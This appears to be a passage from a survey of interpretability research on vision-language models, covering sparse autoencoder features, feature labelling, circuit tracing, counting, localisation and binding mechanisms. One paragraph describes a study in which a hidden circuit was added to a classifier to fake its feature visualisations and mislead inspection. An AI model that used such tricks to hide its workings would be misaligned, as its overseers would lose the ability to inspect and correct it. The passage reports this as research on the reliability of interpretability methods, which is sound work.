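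The most serious consequence for SAEs is that one layer's hidden states would not be enough to identify the concepts. Different sets of regions can have the same Minkowski sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the hidden states accurately but split them into different concepts than the model does. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities. The 61-degree angle between image and text features would also need to be reinterpreted, because it compares directions, not regions. But Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2, which learned without text, and their experiments do not include CLIP or the visual tokens inside a VLM.

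## How can one tell what a visual feature means?

Researchers can compare a text feature with the words that activate it. A visual feature is harder to interpret, because the photographs that activate it may share an object, colour, texture, background and framing.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give an example of a feature from an SAE for a VLM's image encoder. When they showed the VLM the images that most activated the feature, it wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". They then gave it a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's hidden states at every position, and asked what it saw. It described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries, and did not mention a bird.

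The feature probably represents branches, and birds appeared in the images because people often photograph birds on branches. Such photographs can't show whether a feature responds to the bird, the branch or both, but pictures of empty branches and of birds on water could.

### Top images and heat maps

Researchers often add a heat map to each top image to show where the feature is active, but this does not reliably prevent the mistake. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two kinds of caption differed most in how well they matched the active area. In the encoder of InternVL3-14B, the caption based on heat maps named an animal for 125 features that steering had linked to a background. When the researchers hid the inactive patches instead, this happened for only 19 features. The mistake is probably less common among features in general, because the researchers picked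 features on which the methods disagreed.

Hiding the patches where a feature is inactive only helps if the feature is active on the patches that caused the activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they labelled "Despair". In one image it was most active on a patch of floor, but attention had carried the information there from spilled pills elsewhere. The researchers identified the pills with an attribution method, which estimates how much each input patch contributed to the activation.

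To test the attributions, patches were added to a blank image one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when the patches with the highest attribution were added first than when the most active patches were. In a manual inspection of the first 100 features in each layer, mismatches between the active patches and the evidence were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%.

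*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that many features in early layers are active on only a few patches, or even one, so it is hard to tell from a whole image what they mean. The paper instead shows the patches that activate each feature most.

### Features of one patch and features of the whole image

A feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond to a bit of fur. *Beyond Semantics* separates local features from global ones by slightly changing the framing of a photograph:

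1. Cut two crops from the photograph, one shifted by a single patch down and to the right. Where they overlap, the patches contain identical pixels but have different positions and slightly different surroundings.
2. Compare the feature's activation maps in the overlapping area, measuring how far activation would have to move to turn one map into the other.
3. Average this distance over the five images that activate the feature most.

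Features with low scores stay on the same content and count as local, while those with high scores move around and count as global. In one large CLIP model, global features had an average activation of 172 on outlier tokens and 3 on other tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that outlier tokens hold information about the whole image.

The paper then removed each group from the patch vectors and trained simple classifiers on what was left. The second model in the table is the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses:

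| CLIP model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | None | 80.8% | 26.7 |
| L/14 | 4,881 global | 81.3% | 26.4 |
| L/14 | 27,887 local | 78.3% | 13.9 |
| L/14-336px | None | 80.7% | 24.9 |
| L/14-336px | 10,445 global | 82.1% | 24.0 |
| L/14-336px | 22,323 local | 82.9% | 15.5 |

Outlining objects clearly depends on the local features, although that group is two to six times larger. The classification results are less clear, because removing either group from LLaVA's version of CLIP improved accuracy. An unstable position is only indirect evidence that a feature describes the whole image. Some features in the global group were most active on images with little in common, so they may have no clear meaning.

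### Images generated to excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a chosen unit as active as possible, so it doesn't rely on a collection of photographs. Goh and colleagues used it to study CLIP's neurons. Two studies in 2023 gave reason to distrust the method's results.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network's builder can fake feature visualisations, the images generated to show what a unit responds to. The researchers added a small circuit to an image classifier, including a detector that distinguished photographs from generated images. The circuit replaced the visualisation of every unit in the last layer with that of a different unit, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

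Geirhos and colleagues also compared an unaltered classifier's response to a visualisation of a class, such as "cat", with its responses to photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these differed about as much as responses to photographs of unrelated classes. A generated image can therefore activate a unit by a route that photographs don't use. They recommend using such images to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

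In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could use example images to predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

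With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and generated images helped less in every model. The models ranged from 6.8 to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The 80% came from an easier version of the test, in which the new photographs were among the most and least activating in the dataset. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones.

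Later work has mostly replaced single units with SAE features and human participants with AI models, so the 2023 result doesn't show how interpretable SAE features are. Generated images have also returned in a more constrained form. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a real photograph and change one feature in its patch vectors:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) a d

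Here h is a patch's hidden state, a is the feature's activation there and d is the feature's direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate network then turns the edited hidden states back into a picture. Judging from the images that activated one feature most, it could mean pale tail feathers, a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature only made the tail whiter.

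To measure whether such pictures help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features per dataset. It then had to choose which of two similar photographs activated a feature more, where guessing would give 50%. These are the results for DINOv3, an image encoder, on bird photographs and on ImageNet:

| Evidence | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
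| Most activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Most activating images and edited pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Most and least activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures helped a little with birds but slightly hurt on ImageNet. Adding images that barely activate the feature helped more and is much simpler. The edits moved the feature's measured activation in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

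### Names from CLIP and captions from other models

Researchers can use CLIP to name a unit without looking at the images. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison, records the unit's activation on a large set of images. For each word in a list, it also records CLIP's score for how well the word fits each image. It then gives the unit the word whose scores across the images are most similar to the unit's activations.

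As with the text-labelled heads in CLIP, this method can find the right word only if it is on the list. CLIP also has to recognise the property, and Gu and colleagues avoided using CLIP as a judge because it may not tell similar species apart. If birds and branches usually appear together, the two words will have similar patterns, so the method can confuse them, just as a person looking at the top images can.

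A VLM can caption a feature without a word list. Ferrando and colleagues tested their captions by generating images from them and measuring how often such an image activated the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph did. In Gemma 3's encoder, this happened 67.5% of the time for captions from steering, 79.1% for captions from top-activating images with heat maps, and 83.8% for captions that used both.

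Steering therefore adds useful information but gives worse captions on its own. However, this test would not catch the mistaken bird caption, because a drawing of a bird perched on a branch also contains a branch.

### When one model judges another

Many of these evaluations use one poorly understood model to explain another, and sometimes to grade the explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), for example, MedGemma 27B writes a description of a feature from five images. A second copy of the model then sees the same images and has to pick out that description from five candidates, four of which belong to other features. A description of something irrelevant that all five images share would pass easily, and the two copies are likely to overlook the same things.

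Asking the judge to predict a feature's activation is safer, because the prediction can be checked against the model under study. Gu and colleagues did this, although their judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, also wrote the descriptions. The judge's mistakes will usually lower the score, but a wrong description can still score well if the property it names often occurs with the right one.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a chain of models to propose and test a feature's meaning. LLaVA-1.5 captions each of the 16 squares in an image. Gemma reads these captions and the feature's activation in each square for five images, proposes a meaning, and predicts the activations in ten other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In one setup it averaged 0.35 and fell to about zero when the researchers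 shuffled the captions, so the captions carry relevant information. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could result from poor captions, a wrong proposed meaning or poor predictions rather than from the feature itself.

Human judgments can show whether a model is a reasonable substitute for people, as they did for GPT-5 in the LatentLens tests. Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 people a similar task for two features, "branches" and "water". Human and Gemma scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The people predicted the activations less accurately than Gemma did.

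More participants would narrow that interval, but people who see only the top images face the same ambiguity as a model. If every photograph shows a bird on a branch, they may all agree on "bird" even if the feature responds to the branch.

### Known concepts and edited photographs

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use photographs that people have already labelled, which avoids the need for captions. One set is labelled with 312 attributes of birds, such as belly pattern, and the other with the objects in everyday scenes. For each label, they find up to three SAE features such that at least one is active when the label applies and none is active otherwise.

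The rule allows several features per concept because an SAE may split one concept, such as "striped belly", among them. It works better when each feature covers a different kind of striped belly. It doesn't suit an SAE that has one feature for stripes and another for bellies, because it would then also accept a striped wing.

To break up properties that normally occur together, they used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The score for the bird pictures is

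score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matching features are active. Suppose an edit replaces a solid belly with a striped one. If the features for "striped" switch on in 40% of pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

This score fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, differed little between these controls and trained SAEs, but it was designed to assess single features. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the monosemanticity score did not correlate with their own score across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset.

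More features did not always help. With one common type of SAE on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved as the number of features rose to 2,048, but the score on edited pictures peaked with far fewer features and then fell sharply. Some of the matches in the larger SAEs were probably coincidences or reflected properties that occur together. The main limitation of this approach is that it can only test for labelled concepts.

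### Strong activation and causal importance

All these methods mainly ask what activates a feature. In *MICLIP*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Shi and colleagues argue that strong activation is a poor guide to a unit's effect on the output. Their alternative learns a map from a model's hidden states into CLIP's space, using both the input images and the labels the model predicts. For each ImageNet class, they chose the five units closest to the class name, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. They compared this with choosing units by activation strength. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

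| Units | Chosen by | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features in CLIP | Activation | +0.4 | −15.9 |
| SAE features in CLIP | MICLIP | +5.9 | −17.7 |
| SAE features in ResNet-50 | Activation | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| SAE features in ResNet-50 | MICLIP | +3.9 | −11.0 |
| Neurons in CLIP | Activation | −8.1 | −23.3 |
| Neurons in CLIP | MICLIP | +1.1 | −1.5 |

The results for SAE features in CLIP support the argument, but in ResNet-50, an older image classifier, activation strength worked slightly better. Removing the strongly active neurons in CLIP did by far the most damage, but doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, so they probably do more than represent the class in question.

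MICLIP also depends on how well CLIP itself has learned the concepts, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and it is unclear how much the predicted labels help. When the researchers tested SAE features in CLIP on textures that MICLIP had not been trained on, a version that used only the input images gained more from doubling (2.8 points) than the full method did (2.0 points).

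## How do the models count, locate and relate objects?

To explain how a model gets from a picture to an answer, researchers need to know which features activate which others, even when each feature has a well-tested label. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues traced these connections through Gemma-3-4B's language model. Other researchers have studied counting, locating and relating objects one task at a time.

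### Tracing a circuit in Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLP layers, using text, captioned photographs and questions about images. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Ding and colleagues used the same tool on CLIP and DINOv2. Each of Yang and colleagues' transcoders had about 164,000 features, at most 48 of which could be active at a position.

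They then replaced the MLPs with the transcoders. Because a transcoder only approximates its MLP, they recorded what it missed as an error node:

error(x) = MLP(x) − transcoder(x)

Error nodes keep the totals correct, but they have no interpretation. The more of an answer they account for, the less the circuit explains.

Attention complicates this further because its weights change with the input. Yang and colleagues computed the attention weights and normalisation factors once for a given prompt and held them fixed, which makes the connections between features linear. An earlier feature's influence on a later one is its activation times a local weight, as in the circuits Ding and colleagues traced. Here, the weight is the change in the later feature's input for each unit of the earlier feature's activation. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Mars" feature is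 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of "Mars". The contributions from all sources, including error nodes, add up to the later feature's total input. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features linked by their influence on each other and on the answer.

Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that information came from a certain patch, but not why a head attended to that patch. Selecting the right patch is a large part of finding an object.

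### From Mars to Earth

In one example, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". The visual tokens activated features for planets in general, which activated more specific ones. These led to a feature for both the look of Mars and its name, which contributed most to the answer "Mars". A side branch led to features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.

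The researchers also traced the same prompt with a picture of Earth. Then, using the Mars picture again, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those they had found for Earth. The later features and the final answer changed to Earth.

These features can therefore control the answer, at least in the version of the model with transcoders, where the researchers ran the test. But they judged the results by inspection, and a strong artificial signal for Earth might change the answer even if some links in the graph were wrong.

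### A drawn sum and a six-fingered hand

Features that combine visual appearance with verbal meaning appeared only from around layer 20. Simple content may be an exception, since features for small numerals were already active in the lower layers when the model received a picture of the sum 1 + 2.

In the middle layers, the same picture activated visual features for the result, 3. One responded mainly to the area around the 3 on chart axes, and others responded to groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model works out small sums partly with visual features. However, they also found features for mathematical operations in higher layers. They concede that they can't easily separate features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

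Given a hand with six fingers, the model answered "5". The graph contained a direct path from the image through a feature that represents hands and the number five. The researchers found no feature for six objects, although a transcoder can miss features that the model has. The score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7. The model apparently associated hands with five instead of counting the fingers. It is less clear whether the encoder failed to detect the sixth finger or the language model didn't use that information.

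This analysis takes a lot of computing and human effort. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors. Computing one graph took 20 minutes, but finding out what activated its roughly 1,000 features took another 20 processor-hours. People then grouped similar features by hand. To help them, the researchers collected 20 to 100 images related to the picture, such as 30 photographs of sea otters. These images can make a feature's label more precise, but they also make the feature more likely to seem to be about sea otters.

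Yang and colleagues also note that they studied only one model, did little quantitative evaluation, and found many near-duplicate visual features in the graphs. The duplicates may appear because separate transcoders for each layer can't represent a feature that spans several layers. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs more quantitatively, using each tool to pick the image patches most relevant to a word and measuring how much the output changes without them.

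### Counting dots

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, tested models on images of one to ten black dots on a white background. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the dots correctly in 76% of the images, and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 24%. To trace the count through Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots. They copied hidden states from the model's run on one image into its run on the other, and recorded how often the answer changed to the number of dots in the first image.

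Copying the visual tokens had a strong effect before layer 15 of 28, but the effect weakened sharply from that layer on. Meanwhile, the effect of copying the last token grew, peaking at layer 23. Copying the question's tokens had little effect, so the count seems to pass directly from the visual tokens to the last token.

The researchers then patched single attention heads, and 43 of the 784 had an effect above their threshold. To interpret these, they developed HeadLens, which works like the logit lens on the output of one head, with a learned correction for the layer. Two groups stood out:

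- **Routing heads**, mainly in layers 18 to 24, attended to the image and produced number words. For one example, the top word from head 23 in layer 19 was the Chinese for "three".
- **Aggregation heads**, in later layers, also produced number words but paid little attention to the image.

The second name suggests that these heads add something up, but they may only pass on a number from earlier heads. Che and colleagues also point out that a linear probe can read the number of dots with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed the image. The encoder may therefore have done much of the counting already, or the probe may rely on something that varies with the count, such as the total black area. The experiments provide better evidence of how the number reaches the answer than of how the model obtains it.

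More than a third of the heads most important for counting also mattered for other tasks, such as mathematical reasoning, though few mattered for naming colours.

Molmo-7B counts differently, because its developers trained it to write the coordinates of each object before giving a total. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues found in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) that the model attended to one object at a time as it wrote the coordinates. Its attention matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and layer 19 accounted for most of this effect.

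When one of these swaps sent the model ahead to a later object, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. When a swap sent it back to an object it had already counted, it then resumed where it had left off. The model evidently keeps a record of its progress, perhaps in the coordinates it has already written.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on images with at most ten objects. The version trained to point at each object could count up to 15, but the version trained to answer directly fell to 0% accuracy on these larger numbers.

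### Drawing a box around an object

Locating an object is easier to score than describing it, because a model can answer with the coordinates of a box. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 on 2,248 objects in photographs. They kept only objects that all three models recognised in the original photograph but not after an image generator had removed them.

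They compared each box with the correct one and averaged the success rate over three levels of strictness. The table shows how this score changed when they altered the visual tokens at the language model's input:

| Model | Unaltered | Object's tokens ablated | Object's tokens shuffled | All visual tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.3% | 5.9% | 35.3% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.0% | 7.4% | 45.2% | 0.3% |
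| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% | 4.7% |

Ablating a similar number of random tokens lowered the scores by about two points at most. In another test, the researchers copied random tokens from the object into a ring around it, and the predicted boxes grew to match. They call this containerization, meaning that an object's tokens mark its extent and their arrangement inside that area hardly matters. The evidence for this is good in LLaVA-1.5, but InternVL3.5 lost almost half its score when the object's tokens were out of order, so arrangement matters much more in that model.

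Shuffling all the visual tokens barely affected the models' ability to name objects. Naming an object evidently doesn't require the positions of its patches, which are needed to draw a box around it.

InternVL3.5 receives a photograph both as a small overview and as detailed tiles. Ablating the object in the overview lowered the localisation score by 36 points, while ablating it in the tiles lowered the score by 10. The overview therefore supplies most of the information about location.

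Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved using 50 photographs and the versions without the object. They copied one head's output from the original run into the run without the object, and calculated a restoration score from perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Most heads scored near zero, and the important ones were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and 16 to 22 in InternVL3.5. Only one or two of the ten most important heads for naming were also among the ten most important for locating.

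Even so, removing the heads for naming objects also badly damaged localisation. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the models first identify an object and then locate it. Localisation does depend on those heads, but this doesn't establish the order, since the heads might supply information that both tasks need at the same time.

### Features for spatial relations

A model has to do more than locate two objects to say which is on the left. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) used the same head-by-head method to compare how models locate objects with how they answer questions about spatial relations. The two tasks shared three of their ten most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and two in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

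Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, asked where features for such relations come from. LLaVA-MORE-8B uses a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for which SAEs already existed. Naghashyar and colleagues continued training these SAEs on the VLM's hidden states, using 50,000 questions about images. Each feature kept its place in the list, so they could compare its direction before and after. They narrowed down more than a million features in three steps:

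1. Keep the features that were active on questions about images and whose direction had changed the most. About 5% remained.
2. Keep those that were active more often on questions containing words such as "left" or "behind".
3. Replace the question with a general request to describe the objects' positions, and discard features that were no longer active.

They then removed single features from the hidden states of the text tokens and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

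| Relation | Questions about the relation | General questions | Relation questions, random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| To the right of | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Left of | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beside | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

This is good evidence that the model uses these features for spatial questions. The losses are probably larger than for a typical feature, because these are the strongest cases and each was tested on the kind of example that activated it most.

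The evidence that learning from images created the features is weaker. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text and the retrained ones on questions about images, so some directions may have changed because the training data differed. A text model also needs to represent words such as "above", and the general request in step 3 still mentioned positions.

### Keeping the red with the square

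A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a model has to represent which colour belongs to which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

CLIP seems to be bad at tracking which properties belong to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites studies in which CLIP behaved as if an image were an unordered list of properties, but notes that this evidence comes mainly from linear probes. Such probes could miss a more complicated encoding. VLMs that answer in text have an advantage because they receive a separate token for each part of the image, but they still have to find the right tokens when asked about a particular object.

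Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL-7B uses position codes, which represent where an object is regardless of what it is. They gave the model a picture of two objects and a caption that described only one, such as "This is an image with a red square and a", and the model had to describe the other.

To find the heads that carry the position code, they ran the model on a second picture with the two objects swapped, then copied the output of individual heads at the last token from that run into the first. The missing object was the same in both pictures, so copying a head that carried its colour would not have changed the answer. Some heads, mainly in layers 18 to 21, shifted the answer towards the colour of the object already described. These heads had evidently supplied the missing object's location in the second picture, which was the other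 object's location in the first. Another group, mainly in layers 21 to 27, then retrieved the colour from the image.

Assouel and colleagues then edited the patches' keys, the vectors that attention heads compare with a query. They measured the average difference between keys at two positions, added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model report the other object's colour 93 to 99% of the time.

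Kang and colleagues found similar codes at the words that name objects. They placed objects on a four-by-four grid and subtracted each object's average hidden state, which removed most of what was particular to the object:

ID(i, j) = average over objects of [h(object at i, j) − average h(object) over all positions]

Here h is the hidden state at the object's name. The resulting vectors formed a rough grid, with one direction for left to right and another for top to bottom. In 11 models, adding vectors chosen to reverse the answer to a spatial question reversed it in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5% of cases, so some of the effect came from general disruption.

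The codes describe positions in a two-dimensional image, so they may not capture depth well. In LLaVA-1.5, vectors that changed answers about "above" and "below" also changed answers about "front" and "behind". The paper is inconsistent about which of these words correspond, but the overlap could lead the model to confuse height with distance. Kang and colleagues found similar codes for time in video models, which influenced whether the model answered "before" or "after".

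### Where the position codes come from

Cui and colleagues showed that the last token holds a target's position before it holds the target's colour. They also traced the source of this position information in five models. Probes trained on the tokens of three objects in a row could predict whether an object came first, second or third. When they applied these probes to the background, the predictions formed strips. For example, background tokens above and below the left-hand object also encoded "left".

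They then swapped the left and right codes while keeping the colours in place. Swapping only the objects' tokens did not reliably change the answer. Swapping the whole strips did, even when they made the swap as the tokens entered the language model, so the image encoder must have supplied the information.

When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position codes, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Swapping only the objects' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B now changed the answer, so the language model had apparently made its own position codes in those layers.

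Schaumlöffel and colleagues concluded instead that the language model reconstructs the picture's layout from the order of the tokens. Their probes could read a patch's position early in the encoder but mostly could not by the last layers, except at the corners of the picture. The position became readable again inside the language model, and was most readable at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5.

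The two studies tested different models and gave their probes different tasks. Identifying the exact row and column of a patch is much harder than telling which of three objects is on the left. An encoder might preserve the rough order of objects but lose their exact positions. Running both tests on LLaVA-1.5 would show whether the encoder or the task explains the difference.

### Crowded scenes

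Position codes work less well when there are many similar objects. Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the missing object in larger grids:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share colours and shapes | Shared features, position code replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The codes were weaker when objects shared features. In the last column, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 18 with an average taken from pictures of distinct objects with the same target position. This recovered about half of the loss. Since the inserted state supplied the target position, the remaining errors probably arose later, when the model retrieved the object's features, or in processing that the replacement did not affect.

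Haputhanthri and colleagues offer a reason for the confusion. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the tokens for a green T were partly similar to those for a green L and a red T, as they would be if the model represented colour and shape separately. When the model searched for a green T among other letters, it paid more attention to letters that shared its colour or shape than to letters that shared neither. Reusing colour and shape features lets a model represent new combinations but also makes similar objects compete for attention. The attention measurements do not prove that this competition causes the errors.

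### Which mechanisms recur?

The best-supported mechanism is that models use an object's position to find its properties. Assouel and colleagues and Cui and colleagues found it with different tasks, and Cui and colleagues confirmed the sequence from position to colour in models from three families. Kang and colleagues' location codes appeared in 11 models. Several studies also found that a small share of attention heads accounts for most of the measured effect, although patching heads one at a time can miss those that can substitute for each other.

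The important heads for counting, binding and pointing all cluster around layers 18 to 24. However, the models studied, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo-7B, use closely related language models with 28 layers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it would be across unrelated models. In LLaVA-1.5, the heads for locating objects come earlier.

Other findings rest on much less evidence. The labels for the counting heads come mainly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the spatial features from LLaVA-MORE-8B. The evidence for joint features around layer 20, visual arithmetic and the link between hands and the number five comes only from Gemma-3-4B. All of Gemma's visual tokens can attend to one another, unlike those in LLaVA-1.5, so Gemma's circuits may not resemble those of other VLMs.

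## When an answer about an image is wrong, was the evidence missing or unused?

Suppose a VLM is asked the colour of a red traffic light in a photograph and answers "green". The image encoder may not have recorded the colour, in which case nothing later in the model could recover it. Or the visual tokens may have contained the colour but the language model did not use it, perhaps because it favoured an answer learned from text (a language prior). Missing evidence calls for a better encoder or a sharper image, while unused evidence calls for a language model that makes better use of its visual tokens.

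### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues argued that much of the evidence is missing. They collected pairs of visibly different images that CLIP encodes as nearly identical vectors. LLaVA-1.5 gets all its visual information from CLIP, so if two pictures produced identical vectors, it would have to answer any question about them identically.

But nearly identical vectors can still differ in small values that later layers might use. The vectors of CLIP's outlier tokens seem to differ in this way. A detail could also be lost from the class token, which CLIP uses to compare images, but remain in the patch vectors that LLaVA receives.

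Newer support for the missing-evidence explanation is mostly indirect. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* linked neurons in CLIP's encoder to errors in matching objects with their attributes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of visual illusions, found that many models keep the same answer when the picture changes. It lists tangled visual representations, low resolution and language priors among the causes, and an unchanged answer could result from any of these. In contrast, Takishita, Gala and colleagues tested three CLIP-based VLMs in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* and found that CLIP's features, despite their known limitations, give the language model semantic information that it can read directly.

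### Models that do worse than their own encoders

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested encoders separately from the VLMs that contain them. They chose six tasks that depend on the picture and hardly at all on general knowledge. In one of them, semantic correspondence, a dot marks part of an object in one picture, such as an animal's left leg, and the task is to choose which of four dots in another picture marks the same part. To test the encoder, they compared the patch vector at the first dot with those at the other four and took the most similar. To test the VLM, they showed it both pictures and asked for a letter. They also repeated the questions with a blank image. These are the results for CLIP, which had the same weights in both tests:

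| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Low-level matching | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Depth order | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Object affordance (parts with the same use) | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On most of the tasks, the VLM did barely better with the picture than without it. The drop was even larger with DINOv2 as the encoder, from 81.9% to 17.0% on low-level matching. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any.

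The comparison favours the encoder. The researchers specified which patches to compare and how, and for depth they trained an extra network on top of the encoder. The VLM had to find the dots, read the letters and work out what "corresponds" meant. Also, only the adapter in these VLMs had been trained to connect images and text, but three more widely used models, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, showed a similar drop.

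Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. Their comparison of patch vectors worked about as well in most of the language model's layers as in the encoder, so the information was still there. Adding as many as ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. It also increased attention to the dots and weakened the model's preference for particular letters, which appeared even with a blank image before tuning.

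Part of the problem therefore seems to be finding the marked points. *DepthLM* similarly reports that, in estimating distances, one of the two main obstacles for a VLM is identifying which pixel the question refers to. It also reports that fine-tuning on text answers is enough for a VLM to reach expert-level accuracy.

Difficulty in finding the marked points can't explain everything, however. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen et al., 2026) divides the correspondence task by whether the marked part has a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, or has none, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. The markers are the same in both cases. Qwen3-VL-8B's best accuracy was 65.3% for named parts and 47.9% for unnamed ones. Comparing its hidden states directly gave 68.6% and 61.6%, an improvement of 3.3 percentage points for named parts and 13.7 for unnamed ones.

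The contrast was sharper with drawn shapes. The 2-billion-parameter version matched familiar shapes such as stars 97.3% of the time when it reasoned in writing. With invented squiggles it reached only 29.0% at best, although its hidden states supported 74.2%. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap, and training them on the matching task itself worked even better. The models apparently compare words instead of pictures when they can, and do badly when no word is available. The hidden-state scores come from the best layer in each case, which exaggerates the gaps somewhat, but it should do so for both named and unnamed things.

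Attention provides another kind of evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used pictures in which people had marked the region needed for the answer. On average across the dataset, deeper layers gave that region more attention than the rest of the picture, whether the answer was right or wrong. This is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because a model can attend to a road sign even if the encoder has not preserved its lettering. The paper also reports that highlighting such regions raised accuracy in models from four families, which suggests that at least some of the errors involved details the model had encoded.

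### Blue bananas in ten models

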